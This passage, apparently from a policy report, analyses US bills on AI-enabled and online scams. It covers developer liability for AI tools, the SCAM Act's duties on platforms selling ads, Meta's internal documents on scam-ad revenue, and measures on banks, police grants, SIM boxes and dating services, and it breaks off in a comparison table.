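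Others argue that a toolmaker should not be liable for what criminals do with a lawful product. The FTC has moved toward this position. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce unlimited fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chair, dissented, arguing that a tool with lawful uses does not become illegal because somebody might use it for fraud. In December 2025 the agency set the order aside, a decision Winters calls a "corporate pardon". The agency had concluded that its original complaint was legally inadequate and that the order burdened AI innovation.

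Ferguson's argument is strong for general-purpose chatbots. A request for a warm message to a lonely widow looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or a nephew, and existing content filters are little help with such messages. A company liable for every such message would have to monitor its users much more closely or refuse many innocent requests. Offenders could switch to open models, which they can run on their own computers without any company watching.

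It is weaker for voice cloning. When a customer uploads a recording of a particular person, the company can ask that person to read out a random sentence before it creates the clone. The check costs little, and the company doesn't have to judge what the customer will later say. It would not stop an offender who uses downloadable software, but it would block the cheapest and easiest method, and it might well have protected the Ohio mother. Congress could require the check without making companies liable for every fraud that follows.

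The Klobuchar and Capito bill falls between the two positions. A company would be liable only if it should have known that a particular customer was impersonating somebody, which is narrower than liability for any foreseeable harm. The bill does not specify how closely a company must check its customers. A regulator could treat a missing consent check as evidence that the company should have known, but a court might disagree. Winters's explicit requirement would therefore give companies and victims more certainty.

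The White House has asked Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI scams on older people, according to Legis1. Liability for developers is more divisive. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for new AI regulation and promoted a plan to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. That put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers,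 according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The House draft could help scam victims if its final terms cover harm that a criminal causes with somebody else's AI. The Hawley and Murphy bill is about hacking, so it would apparently not apply to a chatbot that persuades a victim to send money.

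## The SCAM Act and the duties of platforms that sell advertising

In late 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported the figure on November 6, 2025, in the first of several stories on Meta's internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes these stories. Three months after the first story, two senators introduced the SCAM Act, which would require platforms to screen the advertisements they sell. The office of Senator Ruben Gallego, who sponsored the bill with another senator, cited Reuters when it announced the bill.

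### Meta's internal documents

The $16 billion includes advertising for illegal online casinos and banned medical products as well as scams. According to another document, Meta's revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud, was about $7 billion a year. That would be about 4% of its 2024 revenue. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of these advertisements every day. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the company had later found that the true share was lower, but he declined to give the new figure.

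Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company banned advertisers only if the estimate was at least 95%. If the software rated 100 advertisers at 90% and its estimates were accurate, about 90 of them would be fraudsters, but all 100 could keep advertising. A lower threshold would stop more fraudsters but also more honest businesses.

The documents suggest that Meta weighed its own revenue heavily in that compromise. In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

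Meta charged higher prices to likely scammers who fell below the threshold. Stone said the aim was to make them less competitive in ad auctions, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The policy may therefore have reduced scams somewhat, but Meta also earned more from each scam ad it still sold.

Meta expected to pay up to $1 billion in fines over scam advertisements, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the ones that carried the most legal risk. According to a document from November 2024, its leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, not to vet advertisers more closely voluntarily. Stone denied that this was company policy. If the document is accurate, a new law would need penalties far larger than those Meta expected to change Meta's behavior.

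Stone also said the documents gave a selective view, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall could reflect real progress, but people may also stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

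Before the SCAM Act existed, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley responded to the Reuters stories by asking for a federal investigation of Meta (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Call for Federal Investigation of Meta's Profiting from Scams*, 2025).

On February 13, 2026, Gabe Amo, Jefferson Shreve, Jamie Raskin and Erin Houchin of the bipartisan House Stop Scams Caucus (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many people Meta employs to prevent scams, how often it responds to users' complaints, and why it charges suspicious advertisers more. They also asked for year-by-year figures to support Meta's claim that scam advertisements had declined, which outsiders cannot check without the company's data. They requested answers by March 4, but a caucus cannot compel a reply because, unlike a congressional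 committee, it has no subpoena power.

### What platforms would have to do

Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, introduced S. 3774 on February 4, 2026. Representatives Dan Meuser, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Lou Correa, a California Democrat, introduced the companion bill, H.R. 7548, on February 12. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act* (2026) has the same provisions as the Senate bill.

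Under the U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act* (2026), a platform would break the law by displaying a fraudulent or deceptive commercial advertisement if two conditions were met:

1. The platform accepted payment to display it.
2. The platform failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it from appearing.

A platform that took those steps would not be liable under this ban just because a scam got past them. The bill uses the FTC's existing definition of "deceptive" but limits it to conduct likely to cause consumers financial harm.

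The bill would require a platform to verify an advertiser's legal name and physical location before running an advertisement. An individual would have to show a valid government identity document, and a business would have to show that it legally exists and that the person buying the advertisement is connected with it. The platform would also need the advertiser's contact details and reasonable safeguards against false, stolen or synthetic identities.

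Besides these checks, each platform would need a program to detect impersonation, which could catch a deepfake of a celebrity or a copy of a bank's logo. The platform would also have to use both software and human reviewers to look for fraudulent advertisements, and give users a clear way to report them.

The text does not define "advertiser", which could leave a large gap. In China, Meta sells most of its advertising through 11 large agencies, which share their accounts with smaller agencies that deal with the actual clients. If a platform only had to verify an agency, the scammer behind the advertisement could remain anonymous. The FTC would have a year to write detailed regulations, which could require platforms to verify the actual client.

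The bill covers websites and apps that "predominantly" provide a forum for material from users, such as social networks, video-sharing services and virtual reality environments. Facebook and TikTok clearly fit that definition, and YouTube very probably does. Google's search engine probably does not, although scammers can buy advertisements on it. The European Union's planned rule on financial advertisements covers large search engines as well as platforms.

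The bill sets no minimum size for platforms, so it would also apply to a hobby forum with a few thousand members. Many such sites let an outside advertising network fill their ad space and never deal with the advertisers. The forum would still seem to have the duty to verify, because it accepts payment to display the ads. Congress or the FTC could let small sites rely on the network's checks, but the text does not provide for this.

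### A reported deepfake and the 96-hour limit

Suppose a social network runs an advertisement that uses a deepfake of a famous investor to promote a fake trading site. A user reports it at 9 a.m. on Monday. The platform has 72 hours to investigate, until 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it decides at that deadline that the advertisement breaks the law, it has another 24 hours to remove it. The advertisement can therefore stay up until 9 a.m. on Friday, 96 hours after the report, without the platform missing a deadline.

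The limit is shorter if the platform decides sooner, because the 24 hours run from its decision. If it reached a decision six hours after the report, it would have to remove the advertisement within 30 hours of the report. It would also have to tell the user the result within 24 hours of the end of the investigation. It could remove the advertisement while investigating, but it would not have to.

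The 96 hours start only when someone reports the advertisement or the platform's own system detects it, so an advertisement that ran unnoticed for a week could be visible for a total of 11 days. The platform must "conduct an investigation" within 72 hours, which most naturally means finishing it, but a company could argue that it only has to start the investigation in that time.

A platform could safely use the full 96 hours only if it had taken the other required steps. If it had never checked the advertiser's identity, it could be liable from the moment the advertisement appeared, however quickly it responded to the report.

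In a test, Horwitz bought advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, an absurdly high return. He planned to spend about $300. Within four days, the advertisements had drawn well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries. Horwitz told the people who had contacted him that he was a reporter, but a real scammer could have moved them to a private chat before the platform had to remove anything.

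The scammer could also use AI to easily make a slightly different video and submit it under another account, which would give the platform a new set of deadlines. Shorter deadlines would help, although rushed reviews would cause more mistakes. Congress could instead require platforms to pause reported investment advertisements during the investigation. Honest firms might lose a few days of advertising, but the pause could protect people who would otherwise lose their retirement savings in that time.

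### Lawsuits, penalties and Section 230

The FTC could treat a violation as a breach of one of its rules, which would give it the faster route to refunds and civil penalties. The penalties apply per violation, but the bill does not specify whether each advertisement, each day or each display counts as a violation. For a company that shows billions of scam advertisements a day, the method of counting would largely determine whether the penalties exceeded its revenue from them.

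State attorneys general could also sue in federal court on behalf of their residents. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and could not sue a company over violations covered by a pending FTC case against it. These suits would matter most if the FTC lacked the staff or the will to enforce the law.

Anyone injured by a violation could sue for actual damages and a court order to stop it. A judge could triple the damages if the platform acted willfully or knowingly. A woman who lost $20,000 through a fake investment advertisement could then receive up to $60,000, plus her legal costs. She would have to show that the platform's violation caused her loss, which might be hard if she spent three months talking to the scammer on another service before paying. The right to sue covers any injured "person", so a financial adviser whose face scammers had used might also be able to sue.

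Most of these suits would face a Section 230 defense today. The SCAM Act would remove platforms' Section 230 protection from liability as publishers, but only for violations of the Act. Fox Rothschild's *Congress Targets Scam Ads on Social Platforms* explains that the bill targets the sale of advertisements rather than users' speech to avoid direct conflicts with Section 230. That describes the bill's aim fairly well, but its sponsors evidently did not think the distinction was enough, since they included an explicit exception to Section 230.

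The bill would leave state laws in place, but its exception to Section 230 would not apply to claims under them, so a platform sued under a state law could still invoke Section 230. Platforms could raise that defense against claims under New York's bill on fraudulent social media advertising, for example, if it became law.

Generative AI may also weaken the platforms' defense under current law. When Horwitz submitted his test advertisements, Meta's software suggested ten alternative versions, some with AI-generated people. One included the phrase "start earning a steady weekly income with our proven system". Section 230 does not cover material that a platform helps to create, so a victim could argue that Meta was partly responsible for such wording. The SCAM Act would apply equally whether the advertiser or the platform's software wrote the text.

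### The presumption for approved programs

A platform could reduce its legal risk by submitting its detection program to the FTC for approval. The program would have to include the identity checks, impersonation safeguards, detection systems and reporting tool. If the FTC approved it, the law would presume that the platform had taken reasonable steps, as long as the platform could show that it was following the program and giving it enough resources.

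This would give companies a reason to invest before a scam occurs. It would also let the FTC inspect each program and reject weak ones, although the bill sets no deadline for its decisions. But approval could protect a program that seems sound in writing and catches few scams, because the bill requires no particular reduction in scam advertisements. The FTC could ask for evidence of results, but later FTC leaders might be less demanding.

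The presumption would not apply in an enforcement case if the FTC found that the platform had not followed its own program. It also covers only the ban on displaying scam advertisements. The deadlines for investigation and removal are separate duties, so a victim could apparently still sue an approved platform that left a reported advertisement up for two weeks.

### Scams that the bill would not reach

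The bill does not cover unpaid posts, private messages or telephone calls. According to a Meta presentation from December 2024, users of its platforms encountered 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, in addition to the 15 billion scam advertisements. By that count, about 59% of the scam attempts were unpaid. This percentage reflects how often people see scams, not how much money they lose.

One case in the Reuters stories shows how much harm scams in unpaid posts can do. Hackers took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment to her friends. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports, but the account stayed online for about a month. A former army officer who knew her lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues also lost money. Because nobody paid to display the posts, the SCAM Act's deadlines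 would not have applied even if this had happened in the United States.

The bill would also not have helped the Ohio mother, because the scam against her began with a phone call. It could help with scams that begin with an advertisement and continue elsewhere. In March 2025, federal prosecutors described a stock scam that used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw people into WhatsApp groups, where false investment advisers persuaded them to buy overpriced shares. The FBI seized $214 million in proceeds. The SCAM Act would not regulate the WhatsApp conversations, but blocking the advertisements could have kept many victims from joining the groups.

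The SCAM Act would impose no new duties on banks, cryptocurrency exchanges or telephone companies. But it would require the FTC to report to Congress within nine months on gaps in the rules for digital payments and on whether platforms and banks should share more information.

### Why banks and consumer groups support the bill

Banks argue that they see scams too late. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators introduce bill requiring online platforms to crack down on scam ads* (2026) quotes Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, as saying that "we need to prevent scams before they ever reach a bank". Bankers' associations also told Congress in a joint letter that paid advertisements are "not neutral or passive user content", ABA Banking Journal reported. A platform takes money for an advertisement and chooses who sees it, so it has more control and responsibility than it has over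 an ordinary post.

Banks also have an interest in this argument, because a law aimed at platforms could reduce the pressure on Congress to make banks refund authorized payments. That is no reason to reject the argument, but it does not follow that platforms should carry the whole burden, since a bank may have a last chance to stop a payment that began with an advertisement.

AARP, which represents older Americans, supports the bill because criminals use social media advertisements to target older adults. FTC data partly support this focus on social media, but the oldest victims might benefit least from the bill, since people aged 80 and over lost more money to phone scams than to social media scams.

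Meuser uses figures less carefully in his case for the bill. He put Americans' fraud losses at almost $200 billion and said half of them began on social media, according to the Office of Representative Dan Meuser's *Meuser, Correa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on Predatory Online Scammers* (2026). The $200 billion is the FTC's high estimate, rounded up. The same announcement attributes nearly half of scams, not half of losses, to social media. These shares can differ greatly. In Britain, most cases but only a third of losses begin on platforms.

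Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America also support the bill. Winters, who represents the federation, argues that companies with the data, tools and financial incentives to identify scam advertising should have a duty to prevent, remove and report it. In April 2026 the federation sued Meta on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, D.C., accusing it of knowingly allowing scam advertisements and misleading people about its safeguards. The SCAM Act would give future plaintiffs a direct claim over the advertisements themselves.

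Winters also cites a survey in which 91% of older adults wanted platforms to reduce scam advertisements. The question followed an explanation of how platforms profit from these advertisements, which probably increased support, though most people would want fewer of them anyway. The survey does not show how much inconvenience or cost people would accept.

A national standard could also stop scammers from moving between platforms. *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) points out that a scammer rejected by one company can try another with looser checks. Check My Ads, a nonprofit, wants identity checks for all advertisers and promotes a model bill for states, the SAFE Platforms Act. A federal law would prevent scammers from switching platforms better than a few state laws would, if it covered the search engines and advertising networks they would turn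 to next.

### How much identity checks would help

Meta's own tests provide some of the best evidence on advertiser verification. Verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in Taiwan and Singapore, which require it. Meta also found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan had produced twice as much problematic advertising as those that submitted their details. Stone has nevertheless called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside more effective tools.

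Taiwan's government reported much larger falls, of 96% in investment scam advertisements and 94% in those that impersonated people. These figures cover particular kinds of scams and a longer period. Taiwan had also introduced its own AI system to scan advertisements and a website where citizens could report them, so identity checks cannot explain the whole decline.

Even a successful law might have only a modest effect on total fraud. In May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. If half of those scams began with a paid advertisement, and identity checks prevented 29% of that half, the checks on Meta's platforms would stop about 5% of American scams. This is a rough estimate, because the one-half figure is a guess and the calculation omits other platforms and the bill's other safeguards. But a reduction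 of that size would still be worthwhile, given how much Americans lose to scams.

Some scammers will get through the checks. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that fraudulent advertisers used stolen accounts and AI-generated documents. Scammers could also pay a real person to register, but that would make the scheme more expensive and give investigators a name, which they often lack today.

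Verification in one country may also move scams to others. When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its system showed their advertisements more often in other markets, so Americans may already see some of the scams that Taiwan keeps out. An American law would probably push some scams to countries with weaker rules. That would harm people there, but it does not justify leaving Americans unprotected.

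The size of the penalty seems to have mattered in Taiwan. Regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, and Meta rushed to comply after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits there. This supports the case for large penalties per advertisement. The SCAM Act does not specify how to count violations, and Taiwan's experience makes that omission more important.

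### Costs for platforms and small advertisers

The clearest objections from industry and civil liberties groups concern similar proposals, not the SCAM Act itself. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, argued that a Kansas bill on online advertising fraud imposed extensive duties that would be hard to carry out at scale and might keep smaller competitors out of the market. That objection applies to the SCAM Act too, because it has no exemption for small platforms. If it had one, however, scammers could move to the exempt sites.

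Meta could afford the cost, though it would be large. The company estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or roughly $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels. Part of that revenue comes from scams and other prohibited advertising, and cutting it off is one purpose of the law. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, so it is hard to argue that a large platform cannot do this.

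Small advertisers could feel the cost of verification more. A company that works with Google on verification quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. If a platform passed this on, a baker's $50 holiday promotion would cost 40% more. A single charge would matter little to a baker who advertised every month, but it might deter someone trying advertising for the first time. The bill does not bar platforms from charging for the check, nor does it let one platform rely on another's check.

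CCIA also objected that the Kansas bill would let people sue for at least $10,000 per violation, even with little evidence of harm. The SCAM Act sets no minimum. A plaintiff would recover damages for an actual loss, possibly tripled, but the bill also lets courts order unspecified "penalties". A committee could reduce the risk of speculative lawsuits by defining or removing that word.

### Privacy and mistaken removals

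Identity checks would require platforms to collect passports, driver's licenses and addresses from millions of people. Criminals could use data stolen in a breach to commit more fraud. The bill does not limit how long platforms could keep the documents or what else they could use them for.

The duty to verify would also cover non-commercial advertisements, because the section on identity checks refers to every paid advertisement, while the central ban covers only "commercial" ones. A person who paid to promote a support group for victims of domestic violence would therefore have to give the platform a name and physical location. Supporters can reply that Facebook has required identity documents for political advertisements in the United States since 2018, and that the SCAM Act does not require platforms to publish an advertiser's details. Still, requiring platforms to delete the documents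 after checking them would remove much of the risk without helping scammers.

Platforms might also remove honest advertisements to avoid liability. The bill would make leaving a scam up expensive, but would keep the part of Section 230 that protects platforms when they remove objectionable material in good faith. An honest shop whose advertisement was removed would have little legal recourse, and the bill gives it no right of appeal. A competitor could exploit this by filing false reports.

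The risk that platforms would remove honest advertisements is somewhat limited. A report would trigger an investigation, not automatic removal, and platforms have a financial reason to keep honest advertisements. The First Amendment also gives little protection to misleading commercial advertising. But platforms would be under more pressure to remove too much if courts imposed a large penalty for every scam that got through. It would be sensible to give advertisers a right to a quick human review.

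The digital rights group EFF argued that the SAFE Tech Act, an earlier proposal to restrict Section 230's protection for paid content, was based on a misunderstanding of how people pay for online services. It also argued that the bill's provisions on court orders would invite lawsuits simply to remove speech. The SCAM Act is much narrower because it applies to advertisements on platforms, not to every service that a user pays to host a website. However, it lets private plaintiffs seek court orders and sets no special safeguards for lawful speech. A judge would have to find a violation before issuing a final order, which makes abuse less likely, but a small platform would still have to pay to defend itself.

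### Progress in Congress

Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, became a cosponsor of the SCAM Act in March 2026, and The Vermont Country Store, a retailer in his state, endorsed it, according to his office's *Welch Joins Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on Online Scams* (2026). Honest retailers have good reason to support the bill, because fake shops copy their names and compete with them for advertising space.

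Neither chamber has recorded any action on its bill since referring it to committee. The Senate bill was still with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracker. BillTrack50's *HR7548* listed no action on the House bill after its referral in February. Neither committee appears to have held a markup or released an amended version, so the gaps in the original text remain.

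## Bills on police, banks and federal coordination

Bills that require less of private companies have moved further than the SCAM Act. In 2026 the House voted 414 to 2 for a bill on suspicious withdrawals from mutual funds, and it passed another bill, on police grants, with wide support from both parties. A House committee approved two more with no votes against. Most of these bills permit an action or require a report, so few members of Congress have much reason to oppose them.

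### Thirteen agencies without a common strategy

In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies were not working together against consumer scams and recommended a government-wide strategy, according to Bracken (2026), in *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts*. Several of the bills address this lack of coordination. At least 13 agencies do some work against scams, largely independently and each under its own mandate. A bill from the U.S. Congress cites that count and the GAO's recommendation that the FBI lead the work on a national strategy. In January 2026, the GAO reported a "mixed" response from the agencies.

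Victims face the same problem when they report a scam, because eight federal agencies take complaints. Sen. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, gives the example of a tax scam, which a victim could report to the FBI, the FTC, the Internal Revenue Service or the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters. If 40 victims of one gang split their complaints evenly among those four, each agency would receive ten and might not open a case.

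The agencies share some complaints through the FTC's database, but this does not settle which agency should act on a complaint, the main subject of the GAO's recommendation.

### A yearly report on AI and financial crime

On May 13, 2026, the House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 2152 52 to 0, according to America's Credit Unions' *Credit union-backed fraud, AI bills clear House committee* (2026). Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill with Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill's full title is the Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities (AI PLAN) Act.

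The bill would have the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments report to Congress every year on the risks of financial crime committed with AI and the tools available against it. The departments would consult other agencies and include recommended laws and best practices in their reports. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) estimates that the work would cost less than $500,000 a year and about $1 million in total through 2031.

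That is a small sum, and the bill would not require any company or agency to follow the recommendations. The report would add little if it only summarized existing complaint figures, but it could be useful if the departments collected new data, such as how often banks find a cloned voice or an AI-generated identity document.

The committee formally sent the bill to the full House on June 24 (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities Act*, 2026).

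### Delays on suspicious withdrawals from mutual funds

The House passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act, H.R. 2478, by 414 to 2 in June. Its sponsor is Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican. When an investor asks a mutual fund to buy back shares, the fund normally has to pay within seven days. The bill would let a fund or its agent delay the payment if it reasonably believed that somebody was exploiting the investor.

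Suppose an 80-year-old widow asks to withdraw all $200,000 she has in a mutual fund. She tells the fund's phone agent that a federal officer told her to move her savings to a safe account. The agent recognizes a common scam, and delaying the payment gives the fund time to call her family or the authorities. If the fund paid on schedule, she would probably send the money to the scammer within hours.

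The bill covers seniors and people who cannot protect their own interests. It would not protect a healthy 45-year-old man who sells his fund shares to invest on a fake trading site, although he may be just as deceived. It also does not cover savings in ordinary bank accounts.

Funds can already delay such payments under guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the bill would put that guidance into law, as Schoeff explains. The practical change may therefore be modest. But guidance is easier to withdraw than a statute, and a fund that fears a customer's lawsuit has more reason to rely on a statute. The bill would also have the SEC send Congress recommendations for further changes.

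A delay can harm honest customers. An 80-year-old may need the money to buy a house or want to give it to a nephew whom the fund's staff distrust. Requiring a reasonable belief limits mistaken delays, but the company still makes the first judgment.

### The "Fighting Back" report

On July 22 the Republican members of the House Financial Services Committee published *Fighting Back*, a report of more than 100 pages with 16 findings and 16 recommendations. They had held hearings and three private meetings with companies, police and regulators. They accept the FTC's high estimate of losses with little discussion, but their findings about how the government works are more specific.

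The report found that federal prosecutors concentrate on the largest cases because they receive so many fraud reports. Each U.S. attorney's office sets its own minimum loss for opening an investigation, so a loss that qualifies in one district may be too small in another. The report recommends adding up the losses of different victims of the same scheme, so that a gang could not escape attention by taking a moderate sum from each.

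The Republicans also found that no part of the government is in charge of the whole effort, and that companies hesitate to share information about scammers because doing so may break privacy or banking rules. Agencies use the words "fraud" and "scam" differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

The main recommendations include:

- task forces that bring agencies together, and a single system for reporting scams
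- sanctions on the operators of scam compounds and on foreign officials who protect them
- identity checks on advertisers, with the SCAM Act as a bill for Congress to consider
- more freedom for banks to share information and delay payments
- a national education campaign comparable to the "Smokey Bear" advertisements against forest fires

The Treasury has already acted on part of the fourth point. In June its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) clarified what banks may share with each other to stop scams (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). A bank that closes a scammer's account could then warn other banks before the scammer opens a new one. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the guidance but wants Congress to write the protection into law. *Fighting Back* asks the FCC and FTC for similar guidance for the companies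 they regulate, because a telephone company or dating service may see the scam weeks before a bank does.

If one bank wrongly labels a customer a scammer and shares that label, several others may refuse the customer an account, perhaps without saying why. The report barely addresses this risk. A law that protects banks from lawsuits for sharing such information in good faith should also give customers a way to correct errors.

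Small banks may need better technology as well as permission. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, including one in rural Indiana with two employees, according to *Taking on Cyber Scams*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A bank that small has nobody to monitor incoming warnings. *Fighting Back* supports H.R. 8671, which would let regulators set up a pilot program to give community banks access to new detection technology.

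### Longer holds on incoming money

*Fighting Back* also urges Congress to pass the STOP Payments Fraud Act, H.R. 9331. Federal law limits how long a bank can wait before letting customers use money they have received, generally until the next business day for a wire. The bill would add an exception for suspected fraud and let banks hold incoming wires longer. It would also let regulators remove Treasury checks and cashier's checks from the fastest deadlines.

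This could have helped the Ohio mother in the voice-clone example, who realized the same evening that she had been deceived. If the receiving bank had noticed that the account was new and had never received that much money, it could have held the funds past the next day while her bank asked for them back.

The bill would allow that hold but not require it, and the receiving bank would still owe her nothing if it let the scammer withdraw the money. The bank's main reasons to act would be its reputation and its duties under money-laundering law. British banks have the same tool, but the receiving bank there pays half of the refund, which gives it a much stronger financial incentive to look at the account.

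The Republicans chose to support slower payments but not to shift losses from authorized payments onto banks, Pape (2026) reported in *GOP fraud plan*. *Fighting Back* argues that a right to refunds would make customers careless, encourage some to plot with criminals against their own bank, and attract more scammers. Britain's experience with refunds gives this argument limited support so far, partly because few claims have been proven false.

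The R Street Institute's *House Financial Services Committee “Fights Back” Against Consumer Scams* (2026) endorses much of the plan. R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, prefers sanctions on scam compounds to making American banks pay after a scam has happened. It also wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to house a single portal where victims could track their case, as taxpayers can track a refund.

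### Grants for police under the GUARD Act

Victims whose losses are too small for federal prosecutors usually turn to local police, who may never have traced a cryptocurrency payment. The GUARD Act, which the House passed on September 15, is meant to help by letting state, local and tribal police use certain federal grants to investigate financial fraud. Nunn introduced the House bill with Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat.

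The money would come from five Justice Department programs. One pays for training in information sharing, according to Reddick. CSIS names another that trains police to deal with internet and white-collar crime. Police could use the grants to:

- hire and train analysts and investigators
- buy software, including tools that trace cryptocurrency
- improve their data on scams
- hold exercises with banks and appoint an officer as the banks' point of contact
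- learn how to help victims

The contact officer may be the cheapest of these measures and one of the most useful. A bank that suspects a scam late on a Friday needs to know whom to call, because money that has left the country by Monday is very hard to recover. The bill would also expressly allow federal agencies to help local police trace payments.

Press accounts describe police using existing grants, but the bill may also bring new money. CBO's *H.R. 2978, GUARD Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that it would cost $128 million through 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. Both descriptions can be right, because the bill widens the purposes of existing programs and Congress decides each year how much to put into them. If Congress adds nothing, the grant money that police spend on scams will come out of other uses of the same grants.

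CBO expects about 210 police agencies to receive grants averaging $225,000, for a total of $47 million. That is close to the $49 million it projects for 2027 alone, so it apparently assumes about 210 grants every year. About 1% of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies would therefore get a grant in any one year. Spending would start slowly, with about $6 million in 2027 and $15 million in 2028.

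A new permission to spend grants on scams would do little for police departments that cannot get grants, and CSIS doubts that the money will be available. Most of the funds in these programs date from the 2024 budget, and agencies may already have committed them. The program on internet and white-collar crime received $12 million in 2024 and nothing in 2025. The Justice Department asked for $4.8 million for 2026, 60% less than in 2024.

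By CBO's figures, however, the grants would not need to achieve much to justify their cost. The average investment complaint to IC3 involves a loss of more than $118,000, so a $225,000 grant would pay for itself if it helped police prevent or recover two such losses. Nobody has shown that past grants did this. The bill would require the Justice Department to report every year on what the grants paid for, and Congress could ask the department to include the money recovered.

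The bill also calls for a report from FinCEN on the government's work against financial fraud and another on trends. CSIS warned that a single report within two years, as the bill requires, would soon be out of date, and it suggested quarterly briefings.

The Senate version, by Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, came out of committee on February 9, 2026. Its other sponsors include Republicans Chuck Grassley and Ted Cruz and Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons, according to U.S. Congress' *Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception Act* (2026).

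The House passed a bill to end what its supporters call the "scam tax" on the same evening that it passed the GUARD Act. A retiree who empties a pension account to pay a scammer may owe income tax on the withdrawal, even though the scammer has the money. The bill would let such victims avoid the tax, including victims of scams from 2021 to 2025. It is one of the few measures in this Congress that would leave existing victims with more money, though it would not help catch offenders.

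### SIM boxes and dating services

Two narrower bills address how scammers reach victims. Representatives Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, and Rob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced one of them, a bill against SIM boxes, in the week before October 7, according to PYMNTS.

A SIM box holds many SIM cards, the chips that connect telephones to a mobile network. It receives calls from abroad over the internet and relays each one through one of its cards, so the person who answers sees an American number. Someone in Ohio who would ignore a call from Myanmar may answer one that seems to come from Cleveland. Telephone companies also find these calls harder to spot, because they enter the network like any other mobile call.

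A ban on the device could help police, even though people already committing wire fraud will not obey it. Police could seize the equipment and charge its operator, who is in the United States, unlike most of the callers, without first proving which calls were part of a scam. The main drawback is that a ban would also restrict anyone with a lawful use for the equipment, such as a company that tests mobile networks, unless the law made an exception.

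The ban would matter most for the oldest victims, who lose the most to phone scams. Callers could switch to internet calling services or messaging apps, though a stranger's call on an app may look more suspicious than one from a local number. The bill does not appear to have received a vote.

The Romance Scam Prevention Act would require online dating services to warn users who have been talking to an account that is banned for suspected fraud. Services often do not tell these users about the ban. Scammers usually move the conversation to a private messaging app early on, so a victim may still be in touch with the scammer long after the ban. Because romance scams can take months, even a late warning could arrive before the largest payment.

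Some victims would not believe the warning, especially if the scammer had predicted it and offered an excuse. A service might also ban an honest member by mistake and then warn that member's matches of suspected fraud. The bill's progress in the current Congress is unclear.

### Competing plans for federal coordination

At least five bills in Congress would put someone in charge of coordinating work on scams, but they differ on who that should be.

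| Bill | Who would lead | What it would produce | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle Foreign Scam Syndicates Act (H.R. 5490) | State Department | Strategy against scam compounds, sanctions | House committee markup, December 2025 |
| ReportScams.gov Act (S. 4782) | Committee of agencies | Reporting website, action plan, four-year target | Introduction, June 15, 2026 |
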